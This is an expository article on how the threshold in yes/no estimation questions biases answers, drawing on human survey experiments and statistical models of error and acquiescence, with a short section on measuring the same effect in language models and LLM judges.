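# Threshold anchoring in yes/no estimation questions put to people and language models

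## Yes/no estimation questions and what an unbiased answer would look like

A yes/no estimation question asks whether an unknown quantity is above or below a stated number, called the threshold. For example, Grau and Bohner (2014), in *Anchoring Revisited*, asked students in Germany, "Is the Elbe longer than 543 km?" Questions worded "higher or lower than 543 km?" are the same type. Psychologists have shown many times that a number people see before making an estimate tends to pull the estimate towards it. They call this effect anchoring and the number an anchor, so a threshold is one kind of anchor. Most of this research measures an estimate that people give after they have considered the threshold. Researchers have studied much less whether the threshold also changes the "yes" or "no" answer.

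To judge whether the 543 biased an answer, we should compare the answer with the respondent's own opinion about the river, as it would have been had nobody mentioned 543. A wrong answer doesn't prove bias. The Elbe runs for about 1,090 km, so "yes" is correct, but many people think the river is much shorter. The 45 people in Grau and Bohner's pilot study, who saw no threshold, guessed 393 km on average. Most people with that sort of opinion will say "no" and be wrong because they underestimate the river's length, not because the question mentioned 543. If the threshold did move some of them towards "yes", it would bias their answers but make the group more accurate.

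### The unbiased yes rate

Nobody can observe that opinion in someone who has already read the question. Experimenters instead ask separate people from the same population an open question that supplies no number, such as "How long is the Elbe?" Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) set out this method in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* and called these people the calibration group.

Write F(t) for the share of the calibration group's estimates that are no higher than t. Someone who thinks the Elbe is 400 km long, and who does nothing except compare that figure with the threshold, says "yes" to 300 km and "no" to 543 km. In a whole group of such people, the share who say "yes" is simply the share whose estimates lie above the threshold:

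unbiased yes rate = 1 − F(t)

According to Tam (2014), in *The Role of Context-Driven Response Bias on the Standard Anchoring Effect*, a threshold at the 85th percentile of the calibration group's estimates should draw "greater" from 15% of respondents, and a threshold at the median should draw it from half. Jacowitz and Kahneman found 27% at the 85th percentile. Taken at face value, this 12-point gap means that at least 12 in every 100 people gave a different answer from the one their unprompted opinion would have produced. The true number could be larger, because switches from "yes" to "no" cancel out switches from "no" to "yes", and the method cannot identify which people switched.

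To tell whether a yes rate is biased, the experimenter needs to know F well. Grau and Bohner worked from the mean and standard deviation of their pilot estimates. For the Elbe the standard deviation was 300 km, so 543 km is half a standard deviation above the mean, and a normal curve puts 30.85% of estimates beyond that point. But that curve also puts almost a tenth of the estimates below zero kilometres. Guesses about lengths usually have a long tail on the high side. A lognormal curve, which has such a tail, puts only about 21% of estimates above 543 km when it has the same mean and standard deviation. A yes rate of 30% would therefore look unbiased against the normal curve but clearly inflated against the lognormal one. The same problem affects the method in the textbook chapter *Anchoring effect*, which puts the anchors one standard deviation either side of the calibration group's mean.

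The percentile method counts the estimates above the threshold, which avoids any assumption about the curve. But it needs a fair number of people. With 45 people, a share of 30% has a standard error of about seven percentage points. People also tend to guess round numbers, so if many of them guess 500 km, the unbiased yes rate can be far higher at 499 km than at 501 km.

Even a well-measured gap may have a cause other than anchoring. Some respondents tend to answer "yes" whatever the question says. This habit, known as yes-saying or acquiescence, would also push the observed rate away from 1 − F(t).

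"Bias" may also be the wrong word, because a respondent may suppose that whoever wrote the question chose 543 for a reason, and treat it as a hint. Chapman and Johnson (2000), in *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, concentrate on uninformative anchors partly to exclude this possibility, since people can't be faulted for using relevant information. Outside the laboratory, people rarely pick thresholds at random, so moving towards one may be sensible. The gap from 1 − F(t) still measures how far the threshold influenced the answers. That influence is a problem for a pollster who wants to know what people believed beforehand, even if it was reasonable for them to use the threshold.

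### The answer, the probability and the later estimate

An experimenter using the Elbe question can record the yes/no answer, ask how likely the river is to be longer than 543 km, or go on to ask for its length. The threshold might affect any of these responses, and each needs a different standard of comparison.

The standard for the yes/no answer is 1 − F(t). This answer matters most when a survey collects nothing else. Green, Jacowitz and colleagues (1998) found that yes/no questions implied higher average values than open questions, both for matters of fact and for what people would pay (*Referendum contingent valuation, anchoring, and willingness to pay for public goods*).

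The stated probability is harder to check, because F describes how best guesses differ between people, not how unsure each person is. Suppose everyone in a group guesses 400 km but thinks there is a 30% chance that the river is longer than 543 km. The unbiased yes rate is then zero, while the average stated probability should be 30%. Comparing stated probabilities with 1 − F(t) would make these people look biased when they are not.

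Researchers more often judge probabilities against the facts, over many questions. A forecaster has good calibration if the stated probabilities agree with how often the events happen, or, as *CALIBER* (2026) defines it for language models, if answers given with confidence p are correct with probability p. Of all the statements that the forecaster rates at 70%, about 70% should turn out true. (The calibration group owes its name to a different use of the word: its members supply the scale on which experimenters place their thresholds, and their own calibration may be terrible.) The Brier score puts a number on the quality of each forecast. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities p and the outcomes o, coded 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false:

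Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 70% to the Elbe being longer than 543 km scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, someone who gives 30% scores 0.49, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can get a calibration error of zero by attaching its overall accuracy to every answer, right or wrong, so good calibration alone is a modest achievement. Bad calibration isn't enough to show that the threshold affected the answers, since an overconfident person is badly calibrated whatever number is in the question. To measure the threshold's effect, an experimenter has to vary it.

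Researchers have studied the later estimate the longest. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed participants a spin of a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who got 10 and 45% among those who got 65. According to Chapman and Johnson, most anchoring studies have kept this two-step procedure.

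Jacowitz and Kahneman's anchoring index expresses such a result as a single figure. It divides the gap between the median estimates by the gap between the anchors:

anchoring index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, this gives an index of (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36, so the median estimate moved a little more than a third of the distance between the numbers on the wheel. An index of 0 would mean that the two groups gave the same median estimate, and an index of 1 would mean that their medians were as far apart as the two numbers. For quantities that range from tens to millions, a logarithmic version is more convenient because it treats an error by a factor of two the same at every size. Jhang (2026) uses that version for language models in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model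 Judgments*.

Tversky and Kahneman's participants answered a higher-or-lower question about the number on the wheel before giving their estimates, but the published account reports only the estimates. It also includes no estimates from people who saw no wheel, so neither F nor the unbiased yes rate is known for this experiment.

### Why one outcome cannot stand in for another

The missing answers can't be inferred from the index. The wheel moved the estimates by a third of the distance, and it may have moved the answers too, but the first doesn't imply the second. Suppose a person would have guessed 400 km for the Elbe, and the question about 543 km pulls the guess up to 470 km. The later estimate has shifted by 70 km, but the answer is "no" with or without the shift. If the pull always stops short of the threshold, every estimate in the group can move while the yes rate stays at exactly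 1 − F(t).

Similarly, doctors in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors* (2007) judged the chance of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, at 23% after a low anchor and 53% after a high one, but their treatment choices did not differ between the two conditions. A doctor who treats at any chance above 10%, for example, would treat at both 23% and 53%. Choosing a treatment is a different task from answering a yes/no estimation question, but both turn a quantity into one of a few responses, so a large change in the quantity can leave the response unchanged.

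An anchor may also have no effect when the response is on a different scale. Chapman and Johnson describe an experiment in which Kahneman and Knetsch asked Toronto residents whether they would pay $25, or in another group $200, to clean up some lakes. Residents who then estimated the average contribution said $14 after the low figure and $36 after the high one. Others estimated what percentage of residents would pay $100, and their answers, 24% and 29%, showed no anchoring effect. Chapman and Johnson's explanation is that an anchor in dollars affects responses in dollars but not responses in percentages. A nonsignificant five-point difference is weak evidence that the anchor had no effect. Still, a threshold in kilometres and a probability in per cent are also on different scales, which is a reason to measure the stated probability directly instead of inferring it from the later estimate.

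### Putting the question to a language model

All of this also applies to language models. A prompt is the text that a person or program gives a model to respond to. Some of the prompts in *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) closely imitate the wheel. The model is told that a spinner stopped at 10 or 65, asked whether the percentage of Asian countries in the United Nations is higher or lower than that number, and then asked to guess the percentage.

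For a language model, the calibration group is a set of runs in which the same model answers only the open question. Jhang includes such an unanchored baseline for every quantity. Models can be much more uniform than people. If a model answers 1,094 km on every run, F jumps from 0 to 1 at that figure, so the unbiased yes rate is 100% for any threshold below 1,094 km and zero for any threshold above it. A threshold may have little effect on a model this consistent, whether or not its answer is correct.

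A model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. An experimenter can use these probabilities to find how often the model would say "yes" without asking the question hundreds of times. A token probability of 0.7 for "yes" is a yes rate of 70%, which can differ from the probability the model states in a reply. Token probabilities also depend on the wording of the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) scored the same answers from five open models in different contexts. The average score based on token probabilities was 0.149 when the answers followed a bare question and 0.732 when they followed a prompt that asked for a guess and its probability.

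Post-training is further training that turns a model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. It can change the probabilities a model states even when the question contains no threshold. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are more severely overconfident than the base models they came from.

Language models also answer yes/no estimation questions when they grade other models. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) defines an LLM judge as a language model prompted with criteria or a rubric to apply to another model's output. The question "Does this answer deserve more than 7 out of 10?" has the same form as the question about the Elbe, with 7 as the threshold. Its unbiased yes rate is how often the same judge scores the same answer above 7 when prompted for a score without being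 given a pass mark.

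## What human experiments found in the yes/no answer itself

The 27% that Jacowitz and Kahneman found at the 85th percentile comes from an experiment on quantities such as the length of the Amazon and the height of the tallest redwood. For each quantity, they used the 15th and 85th percentiles of the calibration group's estimates as thresholds. Two other groups each said whether the true value was more or less than one of these thresholds. *An Analysis of Dollar Responses to Public Issues* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) describes the results for both thresholds. People judged the low threshold too high 14% of the time, when the calibration group's estimates implied 15%.

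The high threshold produced 12 points too many "more" answers, but the low threshold produced about the right share of "less" answers. If a threshold pulls people's opinions toward it and moves some of them past it, the low threshold should have produced too many "less" answers.

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade attribute the asymmetry to the fact that most of the quantities in the questions could not fall below zero but had no upper limit. This can't be the whole explanation, because percentiles already allow for the shape of the distribution. Fifteen per cent of the calibration group's estimates lay below the low threshold, no matter how closely they were bunched above zero. A full explanation would also have to cover why people react differently to a number near the lower limit, which the three researchers don't address.

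### Why extra acceptances at high values inflate an average

Green and colleagues studied the same bias because it affects a method economists use to value public goods. In a contingent valuation survey, people say what they would pay for something that has no market price, such as cleaner lakes. Many ask a yes/no question, such as whether the respondent would vote for a measure that cost their household $50. Different respondents see different prices, and economists use the share of "yes" answers at each price to estimate how willingness to pay varies across the population. Although the yes/no format produces higher values than an open question, some economists preferred it because they thought it gave respondents a better reason to answer truthfully.

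Green and colleagues recruited visitors at the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco, and asked each five questions. Two were about how much they would pay to save 50,000 seabirds a year from oil spills and to cut car accidents in California by 20%. The other three were about the height of California's tallest redwood, the petrol that car owners use in a month, and the annual rainfall in the wettest place on earth. A calibration group answered all five as open questions. Five other groups first compared each quantity with a threshold set at the 25th, 50th, 75th, 90th or 95th percentile of the calibration group's answers.

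On average, 4.3% of the calibration group's open answers exceeded the highest threshold, but 21.6% of the people asked about that threshold said it was too low. The lowest threshold was above 21.5% of the open answers, but people judged it too high only 15.8% of the time. People leaned towards larger quantities at both ends, which took them away from the low threshold.

Round-number answers might explain a little of the gap at the top threshold. Someone willing to pay at most $400 can truthfully agree to pay $400, but doesn't count as exceeding $400 in the calibration group. To explain all 17 points, though, about one person in six would have had to answer the open question with exactly the threshold figure, which is hard to believe when that figure is so far above most people's answers.

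An excess at high values matters more for an estimated average than an equal shortfall at low values. Someone who would pay at most $30 says "yes" to every price up to $30 and "no" to every price above it. If we plot the unbiased yes rate against price, each person therefore adds a strip to the area under the curve, and the strip is as long as the amount that person would pay. The total area is the mean:

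mean = ∫ (1 − F(t)) dt, taken from t = 0 upwards

A survey that asks only yes/no questions uses the observed yes rate as its estimate of 1 − F(t). If that rate is one percentage point too high at every price between $100 and $400, the estimated mean rises by 0.01 × $300, or $3. If it is one point too low at every price below $5, the mean falls by only five cents. The thresholds for the seabird question ran from $5 to $400, so errors near the top affected the estimated mean far more. A yes rate 17 points too high between $100 and $400 would add about $51 per person.

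Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade report that the mean inferred from the yes/no answers was, on average, 3.43 times the mean of the open answers. The ratio was 2.97 for the three factual questions and 4.13 for the two about money. These figures depend on a curve fitted to the yes rates and extended beyond the highest threshold tested. A method that assumes no particular curve gave ratios of 2.14 and 2.22. These lower figures are probably more reliable, and they still mean that the yes/no format more than doubled the average.

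Respondents' incentives do not easily explain the inflated answers, because the yes/no format inflated answers to factual questions too. A person might have a reason to misstate what they would pay for seabirds, but nobody gains by exaggerating the height of a redwood. Green and colleagues conclude that anchoring is the likely cause. The comparison is weaker evidence against yes-saying, which could also inflate both kinds of answer. In *Models for Anchoring and Acquiescence Bias in Consumption Data*, van Soest and Hurd (2004) point out that if yes-saying played a part, one might expect a bias only at high values.

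### Extreme answers at both ends

Other experimenters did find a bias at low thresholds. I call an answer extreme if it puts the quantity above a high threshold or below a low one.

 

Mussweiler and Strack (1999), in *Hypothesis-consistent testing and semantic priming in the anchoring paradigm*, changed the wording to ask one group whether the quantity was larger than the threshold and another whether it was smaller. According to Tam, the answers at both high and low thresholds were more extreme than the calibration data implied.

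Tam's own experiment kept the two-way wording, with "greater" and "less" as the options. In it, 102 psychology students at the University of Alberta each answered 38 questions. For 28 of these, the threshold was set at the 90th percentile for one group of students, the 50th for another and the 10th for a third. Students clicked a button that supposedly generated the threshold at random, so they had little reason to treat it as a hint. Extreme answers were still more common than expected. At the 90th percentile, 22.3% of answers were "greater", and at the 10th, 14.4% were "less", compared with an expected 10.7% in each case.

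The other ten questions always used the calibration group's median as the threshold. Among students whose remaining thresholds were also medians, 63.5% of the answers to these ten were "greater", compared with about 50% expected from an unbiased group. Attraction to the threshold doesn't readily explain this result, because as many estimates lie below a median as above it. The share of "greater" answers ranged from 47% for the number of babies born in Canada to 85% for the distance Terry Fox ran in his Marathon of Hope. Some of that variation is probably error in the medians, since the 74 people in the calibration group each answered only 48 of the 80 questions, giving about 44 estimates per question.

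Grau and Bohner ran two studies with students at the University of Bielefeld, using the same 25 general knowledge questions. In Study 1, 106 students chose between two directions, such as whether the first Beatles LP came out before or after 1964. In Study 2, 78 students answered "yes" or "no" to questions that named only one direction, like the one about the Elbe. In each study, the thresholds were one standard deviation from the pilot group's mean for some students and half a standard deviation for others. Every student saw both high and low thresholds.

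| Experiment | Threshold | Extreme answers expected | Extreme answers observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jacowitz and Kahneman | 85th percentile | 15% | 27% |
| Jacowitz and Kahneman | 15th percentile | 15% | 14% |
| Green and colleagues | 95th percentile | 4.3% | 21.6% |
| Green and colleagues | 25th percentile | 21.5% | 15.8% |
| Tam | 90th percentile | 10.7% | 22.3% |
| Tam | 10th percentile | 10.7% | 14.4% |
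| Grau and Bohner, Study 1 | 1 SD above or below mean | 15.87% | 27.12% |
| Grau and Bohner, Study 1 | 0.5 SD above or below mean | 30.85% | 37.48% |
| Grau and Bohner, Study 2 | 1 SD above or below mean | 15.87% | 33.25% |
| Grau and Bohner, Study 2 | 0.5 SD above or below mean | 30.85% | 40.05% |

Grau and Bohner combine the high and low thresholds in their percentages, which therefore don't show whether the effect is symmetric. If the excess came only from high thresholds, 38% of the answers there would have to be extreme in Study 1, and just over half in Study 2. The Study 2 figure seems too high for a threshold a full standard deviation above the mean, so some of that study's excess probably came from low thresholds. The answer to nine of the 25 questions is a year, such as the year of Beethoven's birth, and nobody's guess at that is near zero. Separate results for these questions would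 have been a good test of Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade's explanation, but Grau and Bohner don't give them.

The expected percentages also assume that estimates follow a normal curve, which fits guesses about the length of the Elbe badly. The thresholds one standard deviation either side of the mean are 93 and 693 km, and a lognormal curve puts about 4% of estimates below the lower threshold and 12% above the upper one. The average is 8%, half of what the normal curve implies, so the normal curve probably makes the bias look too small for quantities like this one. If the distribution were flat, the normal curve would make the bias look too large. A flat distribution puts 21% of estimates beyond one standard deviation on each side and 36% beyond half of one, which would cut the excess in Study 1 to six points and two points respectively.

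The pilot group of 45 is a smaller problem than it looks. Each question appeared with both a high and a low threshold, so an error in the mean makes the expected share too low at one threshold and too high at the other, and most of the error cancels out. An error in the standard deviation doesn't cancel, and with 45 people the estimate could easily be a tenth too small. The true expected share beyond "one standard deviation" would then be about 18% instead of 16%. Averaging over 25 questions should reduce such errors. It matters more that Grau and Bohner don't describe the people in the pilot group, who may have known more or less than the students in the main studies.

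Grau and Bohner report no significance test for the excess, but the larger differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The 50 students in Study 1 who saw the more distant thresholds gave about 1,250 answers. About 339 of these were extreme, compared with the 198 expected under a normal curve. Answers from the same student are not independent, so the effective sample is smaller than 1,250, but it would have to be far smaller for chance to produce a gap that large. The seven-point excess at half a standard deviation is less certain, mainly because a flatter distribution of estimates could account for most of it.

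### What the answers have in common

The results are much more consistent for high thresholds than for low ones. For high thresholds, the three experiments that report separate figures found 12 to 17 points too many "higher" answers. For low thresholds, the results ranged from six points too few "lower" answers to four points too many.

Part of this disagreement may come from a general preference for "higher", which adds extreme answers at high thresholds and removes them at low ones. If it adds about as many as it removes, averaging the results at the two thresholds cancels its effect. This leaves an excess of about 5.5 points for Jacowitz and Kahneman, 6 for Green and colleagues and 8 for Tam. The calculation is rough, especially for Green and colleagues, whose high threshold was much more extreme than their low one. Still, the three averages are closer together than the original figures,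 and Grau and Bohner's combined percentages also show an excess.

Compared with the unbiased yes rate, people therefore seem to say "higher" too often and to give too many extreme answers in both directions. The excess of extreme answers doesn't prove that the threshold pulled anyone's opinion toward it, because careless mistakes would also produce this excess. When 85% of a group should say "lower", careless mistakes will mostly turn "lower" into "higher".

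Most of these people also knew little about what they were estimating. Jacowitz and Kahneman's participants rated their confidence at 3.85 on a ten-point scale, according to Tam, who deliberately chose obscure quantities for the ten median questions. The comparison is still valid with students if the calibration group comes from the same population, but it doesn't show how a hydrologist would answer the question about the Elbe. Tam's and Grau and Bohner's students also answered dozens of these questions in a row, and Tam found that the thresholds in some questions affected the answers to others. But the museum visitors answered only five questions and showed the largest excess at a high threshold, so a large excess doesn't require a long questionnaire.

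## Models of how a threshold could change a yes/no answer

If a threshold pulls an estimate only part of the way towards itself, the yes/no answer stays the same, and a little algebra shows why. Let x be the estimate that someone would have given without the threshold t, and let w be the fraction of the distance that the estimate moves. The new estimate is

x′ = (1 − w)x + wt

and subtracting t from both sides gives

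x′ − t = (1 − w)(x − t)

If w is below 1, then 1 − w is positive, so x′ is on the same side of the threshold as x. Someone who first thinks the Elbe is 400 km long and then moves 36% of the way towards the threshold of 543 km arrives at 451 km and still says "no". The same is true if the pull is stronger for some people than for others, as long as w never reaches 1.

Herriges and Shogren proposed this model in *Starting Point Bias in Dichotomous Choice Valuation with Follow-Up Questioning* (1996) to explain why people's answers to the first question in a willingness-to-pay survey implied different values from their answers to the follow-up. Other economists later named it the fixed-point model because, as van Soest and Hurd explain, a value equal to the threshold is the only one the pull doesn't change. The 36% in the example is Herriges and Shogren's estimate of w from a survey about cleaner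 water.

The pull can change answers once there is a second question, because the respondent then compares the new threshold with x′ instead of x. Suppose the person who said "no" to 543 km is next asked about 420 km. Using the original estimate of 400 km, they would say "no" again, but using the revised estimate of 451 km, they say "yes". With w at 0.36, everyone whose original estimate was between 351 and 420 km makes this mistake. If the first question had been about 200 km, the pull would have lowered their estimates, and people who originally thought the river was between 420 and 544 km long would have wrongly said "no" to 420 km.

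Researchers who accept the model therefore take the first answer at face value and correct only the later ones. Bhattacharya and Isen (2008), in *On Inferring Demand for Health Care in the Presence of Anchoring, Acquiescence*, did so when they asked Stanford students what they would pay to visit the campus health centre. They applied the pull to logarithms:

ln x′ = (1 − w) ln x + w ln t

The original version can give absurd results when researchers work backwards from x′ to x. If a student is willing to pay $10 after seeing a price of $50, and w is 0.36, the original version implies that the student would have paid −$12.50 before seeing the price. The logarithmic version implies about $4. It also keeps every estimate on its own side of the threshold, since a larger number always has a larger logarithm.

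### The threshold as a hint

The fixed-point model also describes a sensible respondent who treats the threshold as evidence. Suppose a person's belief about the Elbe follows a normal curve centred on 400 km with a standard deviation of 150 km. The person takes 543 km as a hint that is typically wrong by about 200 km, also with normal errors. Bayes' rule then puts the new best guess between the old one and the hint, with

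w = 150² / (150² + 200²) = 0.36

Someone less sure of the river's length would move further toward the hint, but only someone who believed the hint was exactly right would go all the way to 543 km.

*A Test for Anchoring and Yea-Saying in Experimental Consumption Data* (van Soest and Hurd, 2004) overstates the argument by extending it to any Bayesian model, claiming that new information will not move a respondent's best guess past the threshold. *Updating toward the signal* (Chambers and Healy, 2012) proves that the average of a person's belief ends up between its old value and the hint if the belief and the errors in the hint both have symmetric, single-peaked distributions and the errors don't depend on the true value. Without such conditions, the average can end up anywhere.

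One of Chambers and Healy's counterexamples uses a belief with two peaks. To adapt it to the Elbe, suppose someone remembers two German rivers, one 200 km long and the other 600 km, and thinks there is a 60% chance that the Elbe is the shorter one. Asked whether the Elbe is longer than 543 km, they would say "no". But if they assume that the number in the question is within 100 km of the truth, they can validly rule out 200 km, and they say "yes". Few people are likely to have two-peaked beliefs about most quantities, though, so this is unlikely to explain an excess of extreme answers across dozens of general knowledge questions.

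An earlier pull also doesn't explain how a threshold could change the answer. In *A model of the anchoring effect in dichotomous choice valuation with follow-up*, Lechner, Rozan and Laisney (2003) suppose that people revise what they are willing to pay when they see the first price, before they answer. But a partial pull toward the price leaves that amount on the same side of it, so the first answer doesn't change.

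### Errors and automatic answers

To explain the experiments, a model has to put some people on the wrong side of the threshold. Hurd, McFadden and colleagues (1998), in *Consumption and Savings Balances of the Elderly*, do this with random error. In their comparison-noise model, the respondent's estimate stays put, but the respondent compares it with t + e instead of t, where e is an error that averages zero. If the estimates have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the errors have standard deviation τ, and both follow normal curves, then

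yes rate = Φ((μ − t) / √(σ² + τ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. Although the errors average zero, they produce too many extreme answers, just as careless mistakes do.

The idea comes from psychophysics, where people compare the loudness of two sounds or the brightness of two lights. Hurd and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious why anyone would misperceive a precisely stated number. They suggest that respondents may be unsure what the number covers, for example whether "savings" includes retirement accounts. The model requires the comparison to add error that is absent when people answer the open question. Uncertainty about the quantity itself doesn't meet this requirement, because if people's guesses about the Elbe vary from one moment to the next, that variation is already in the calibration group's estimates, and therefore in F.

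This model can also produce results that look like an effect of the first question on later answers. Suppose someone who spends $1,500 a month wrongly says "yes" when asked whether they spend more than $2,000. They then correctly say "no" to $5,000, and the survey records their spending as between $2,000 and $5,000. If errors are larger at the first question than at later ones, a higher starting number will raise the recorded amounts without changing anyone's opinion.

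A simpler possibility is that people give the wrong answer with a constant probability g, however far their estimate is from the threshold. Writing p for the unbiased yes rate, 1 − F(t), van Soest and Hurd get

yes rate = p(1 − g) + (1 − p)g = p + g(1 − 2p)

This is higher than p when p is below one half and lower when p is above it.

Yes-saying needs a different formula. If a fraction a of respondents say "yes" automatically and the rest answer according to their estimates, then

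yes rate = a + (1 − a)p = p + a(1 − p)

The excess, a(1 − p), grows as the threshold rises, because only people who should say "no" can be wrong and a higher threshold means there are more of them. Van Soest and Hurd also consider a leaning towards "yes" that depends on how far the estimate is from the threshold. The respondent adds an amount A to the estimate before comparing it with the threshold, so someone whose estimate falls short says "yes" only if the gap is smaller than A.

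The table shows each model's predictions when the low threshold is at the 15th percentile of the calibration group's estimates and the high threshold is at the 85th. Each figure is the percentage of respondents who place the quantity above the threshold, either by answering "yes" to "Is it longer?" or "no" to "Is it shorter?". Each model's parameter is set to give the 27% that Jacowitz and Kahneman found at the high threshold, except for the fixed-point model, which cannot produce an excess. The noise and leaning models assume normally distributed estimates.

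| Model | "Longer?", low | "Longer?", median | "Longer?", high | "Shorter?", low | "Shorter?", median | "Shorter?", high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed-point | 85 | 50 | 15 | 85 | 50 | 15 |
| Comparison noise, τ = 1.36σ | 73 | 50 | 27 | 73 | 50 | 27 |
| Wrong answers, g = 0.17 | 73 | 50 | 27 | 73 | 50 | 27 |
| Automatic "yes", a = 0.14 | 87 | 57 | 27 | 73 | 43 | 13 |
| Leaning towards "yes", A = 0.42σ | 93 | 66 | 27 | 73 | 34 | 7 |

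Reversing the question's wording makes no difference in the first three models but a large difference in the last two. At the low threshold, Jacowitz and Kahneman's participants judged the quantity to be above the threshold 86% of the time, close to the 87% predicted by automatic answers and far from the 73% predicted by either kind of error. But their question offered "more" and "less", so automatic answers could explain this result only if participants habitually chose "more".

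### Fitting the models to the same answers

The comparison-noise and wrong-answer models look identical in the table because their parameters were set at one pair of equally extreme thresholds. Grau and Bohner's first study could in principle separate them, since it used thresholds at two distances from the mean. Grau and Bohner did not fit either model, so the calculation below is new. It uses their published rates and their assumption of a normal curve.

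At one standard deviation, 27.1% of answers were extreme, compared with 15.9% expected. The normal curve has 27.1% of its area beyond 0.609 standard deviations, so comparison noise must satisfy

1 / √(1 + τ²) = 0.609

with τ measured in standard deviations of the estimates. This gives τ ≈ 1.30. At half a standard deviation, the same noise predicts Φ(−0.5 × 0.609), or 38.0%.

For wrong answers, solving 0.159 + g(1 − 2 × 0.159) = 0.271 gives g ≈ 0.165. At half a standard deviation, where the expected rate is 30.9%, the predicted rate is then 0.309 + 0.165 × (1 − 2 × 0.309), or 37.2%.

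The observed rate was 37.5%, between the two predictions, which are less than a point apart. The 56 students in that condition gave about 1,400 answers, so the standard error is at least 1.3 points, which is too large for these data to distinguish between the models.

A habit of choosing "higher" can't be ruled out either, because the published rates combine results for high and low thresholds. If 33% of answers were automatically "higher", the combined rates would be 27.1% and 37.2%, the same as in the wrong-answer model.

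A more extreme threshold would better distinguish the two models. At three standard deviations above the mean, or 1,293 km for the Elbe, noise of 1.30 predicts that about 3% of people will say "longer", while a wrong-answer rate of 0.165 predicts 17%. The closest available data come from Green and colleagues' highest threshold, which only 4.3% of the calibration group's answers exceeded. With parameters fitted to Grau and Bohner's students, the noise model predicts 15% "higher" answers there and the wrong-answer model predicts 19%. The observed 21.6% is somewhat closer to the wrong-answer prediction, although the people and the questions were different. Neither model fits Green and colleagues' low threshold, where both predict more "lower" answers than the visitors gave.

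The size of the noise is another reason for doubt. For the Elbe, 1.30 standard deviations is 390 km, so a person who thinks the river is 400 km long would have to treat 543 km as if it could easily be 150 km or 930 km. Confusion about where a river begins and ends could hardly cause errors that large. A wrong answer one time in six is easier to imagine, at least among students working through 25 such questions.

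Some surveys seem to contain even more error. Burone and Leitner (2025), in *Correcting for Starting Point Bias in the Elicitation of Willingness to Pay*, asked people in Spain to choose between their present life and one with perfect health but 12.5%, 25% or 50% less money to spend. In a pilot study with only an open question, these cuts were roughly the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of what people would give up, so about 80%, 50% and 20% should have accepted them. Among those who gave definite answers to both the first question and its follow-up, 64%, 58% and 51% accepted the first offer.

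The pilot group was not well matched to the others, but only an enormous mismatch could explain such a flat pattern. All three figures would result if 15% of respondents accepted automatically and the rest had a 37% chance of error, which is not far from the 50% expected from random answers. Burone and Leitner conclude that respondents took the offers into account to some extent, but were biased, made random errors or did not answer truthfully. The offers also affected the amounts people stated afterwards, so careless choices are unlikely to be the full explanation.

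### Whether random error counts as anchoring

Hurd and colleagues call theirs a model of anchoring, which is misleading because it assumes that the questions never change what respondents believe. Slips move the yes rate towards 50% without moving anyone's opinion towards the threshold, and the same person might answer correctly a minute later. Either slips or real changes of opinion can distort what the yes rates show about people's original beliefs, but the remedies differ. Clearer questions and more attentive respondents should reduce slips, but would do little if the threshold had really changed people's minds.

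A change of opinion affects the answer only if it moves some estimates across the threshold. This can happen if the pull overshoots, with w above 1. If a fraction q of people overshoot, regardless of their original estimate, their estimates all land on the opposite side and the yes rate becomes p + q(1 − 2p). This is the wrong-answer formula with q in place of g, so yes rates alone cannot distinguish overshooting from carelessness, however many are collected.

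Memory could make an estimate overshoot the threshold. According to one theory that Grau and Bohner discuss, the question "Is the Elbe longer than 543 km?" makes people look for evidence that it is. Someone may recall that the river rises in the Czech Republic and passes Dresden and Hamburg on its way to the sea, and conclude that it must be 700 km long. Nothing in this process limits the estimate to 543 km. The process would also produce extra "yes" answers when the question asks whether the river is shorter, so reversing the wording can't separate it from yes-saying.

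A partial pull could also contribute if random error comes after it. The person who started at 400 km was 143 km short of the threshold, and after moving to 451 km is only 92 km short. An upward error of 100 km would now change the answer, but would not have before the pull. In general, noise with standard deviation τ added after the pull has the same effect on yes rates as noise with standard deviation τ/(1 − w) and no pull. Anchoring would then make wrong answers more likely, but only in combination with the noise.

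The later estimates give some evidence that the threshold causes more than momentary slips. If 16.5% of the answers in Grau and Bohner's first study had been slips that left the students' opinions unchanged, about the same share of the later estimates should have contradicted the answers before them. Only 47 of 2,650 (1.8%) did. Either the students had changed their minds before they answered, or they answered first and then chose an estimate to match. An experimenter could test this by showing people the threshold and asking for an estimate without first asking the yes/no question. If too many estimates still fell beyond the threshold, a wish to be consistent with an earlier answer could not be the reason.

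## Telling anchoring apart from a habit of saying yes

An excess of "yes" answers at high thresholds could come from a change of opinion, but also from careless mistakes, a habit of agreeing or a preference for the larger of two options. People who have already said "no" to ten high thresholds may also say "yes" to the next one just for variety. Experimenters can separate these explanations from a real change of opinion by changing the threshold, the wording or the surrounding questions. Some of the largest such experiments come from household surveys.

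### Unfolding brackets

Many people can't or won't tell an interviewer how much they own or spend. *Anchoring Effects in the HRS* (Hurd, 1997) reports that in the first round of AHEAD, a survey of Americans aged 70 and over, 46% of those who owned shares gave no figure for their value. When someone gives no figure, interviewers ask a yes/no estimation question, such as "Was it $2,000 or more?" After a "yes" they ask about a higher threshold, and after a "no" about a lower one, until they have placed the amount between two thresholds. Survey researchers call these questions unfolding brackets. Most people who refuse to state an amount will answer at least one of them.

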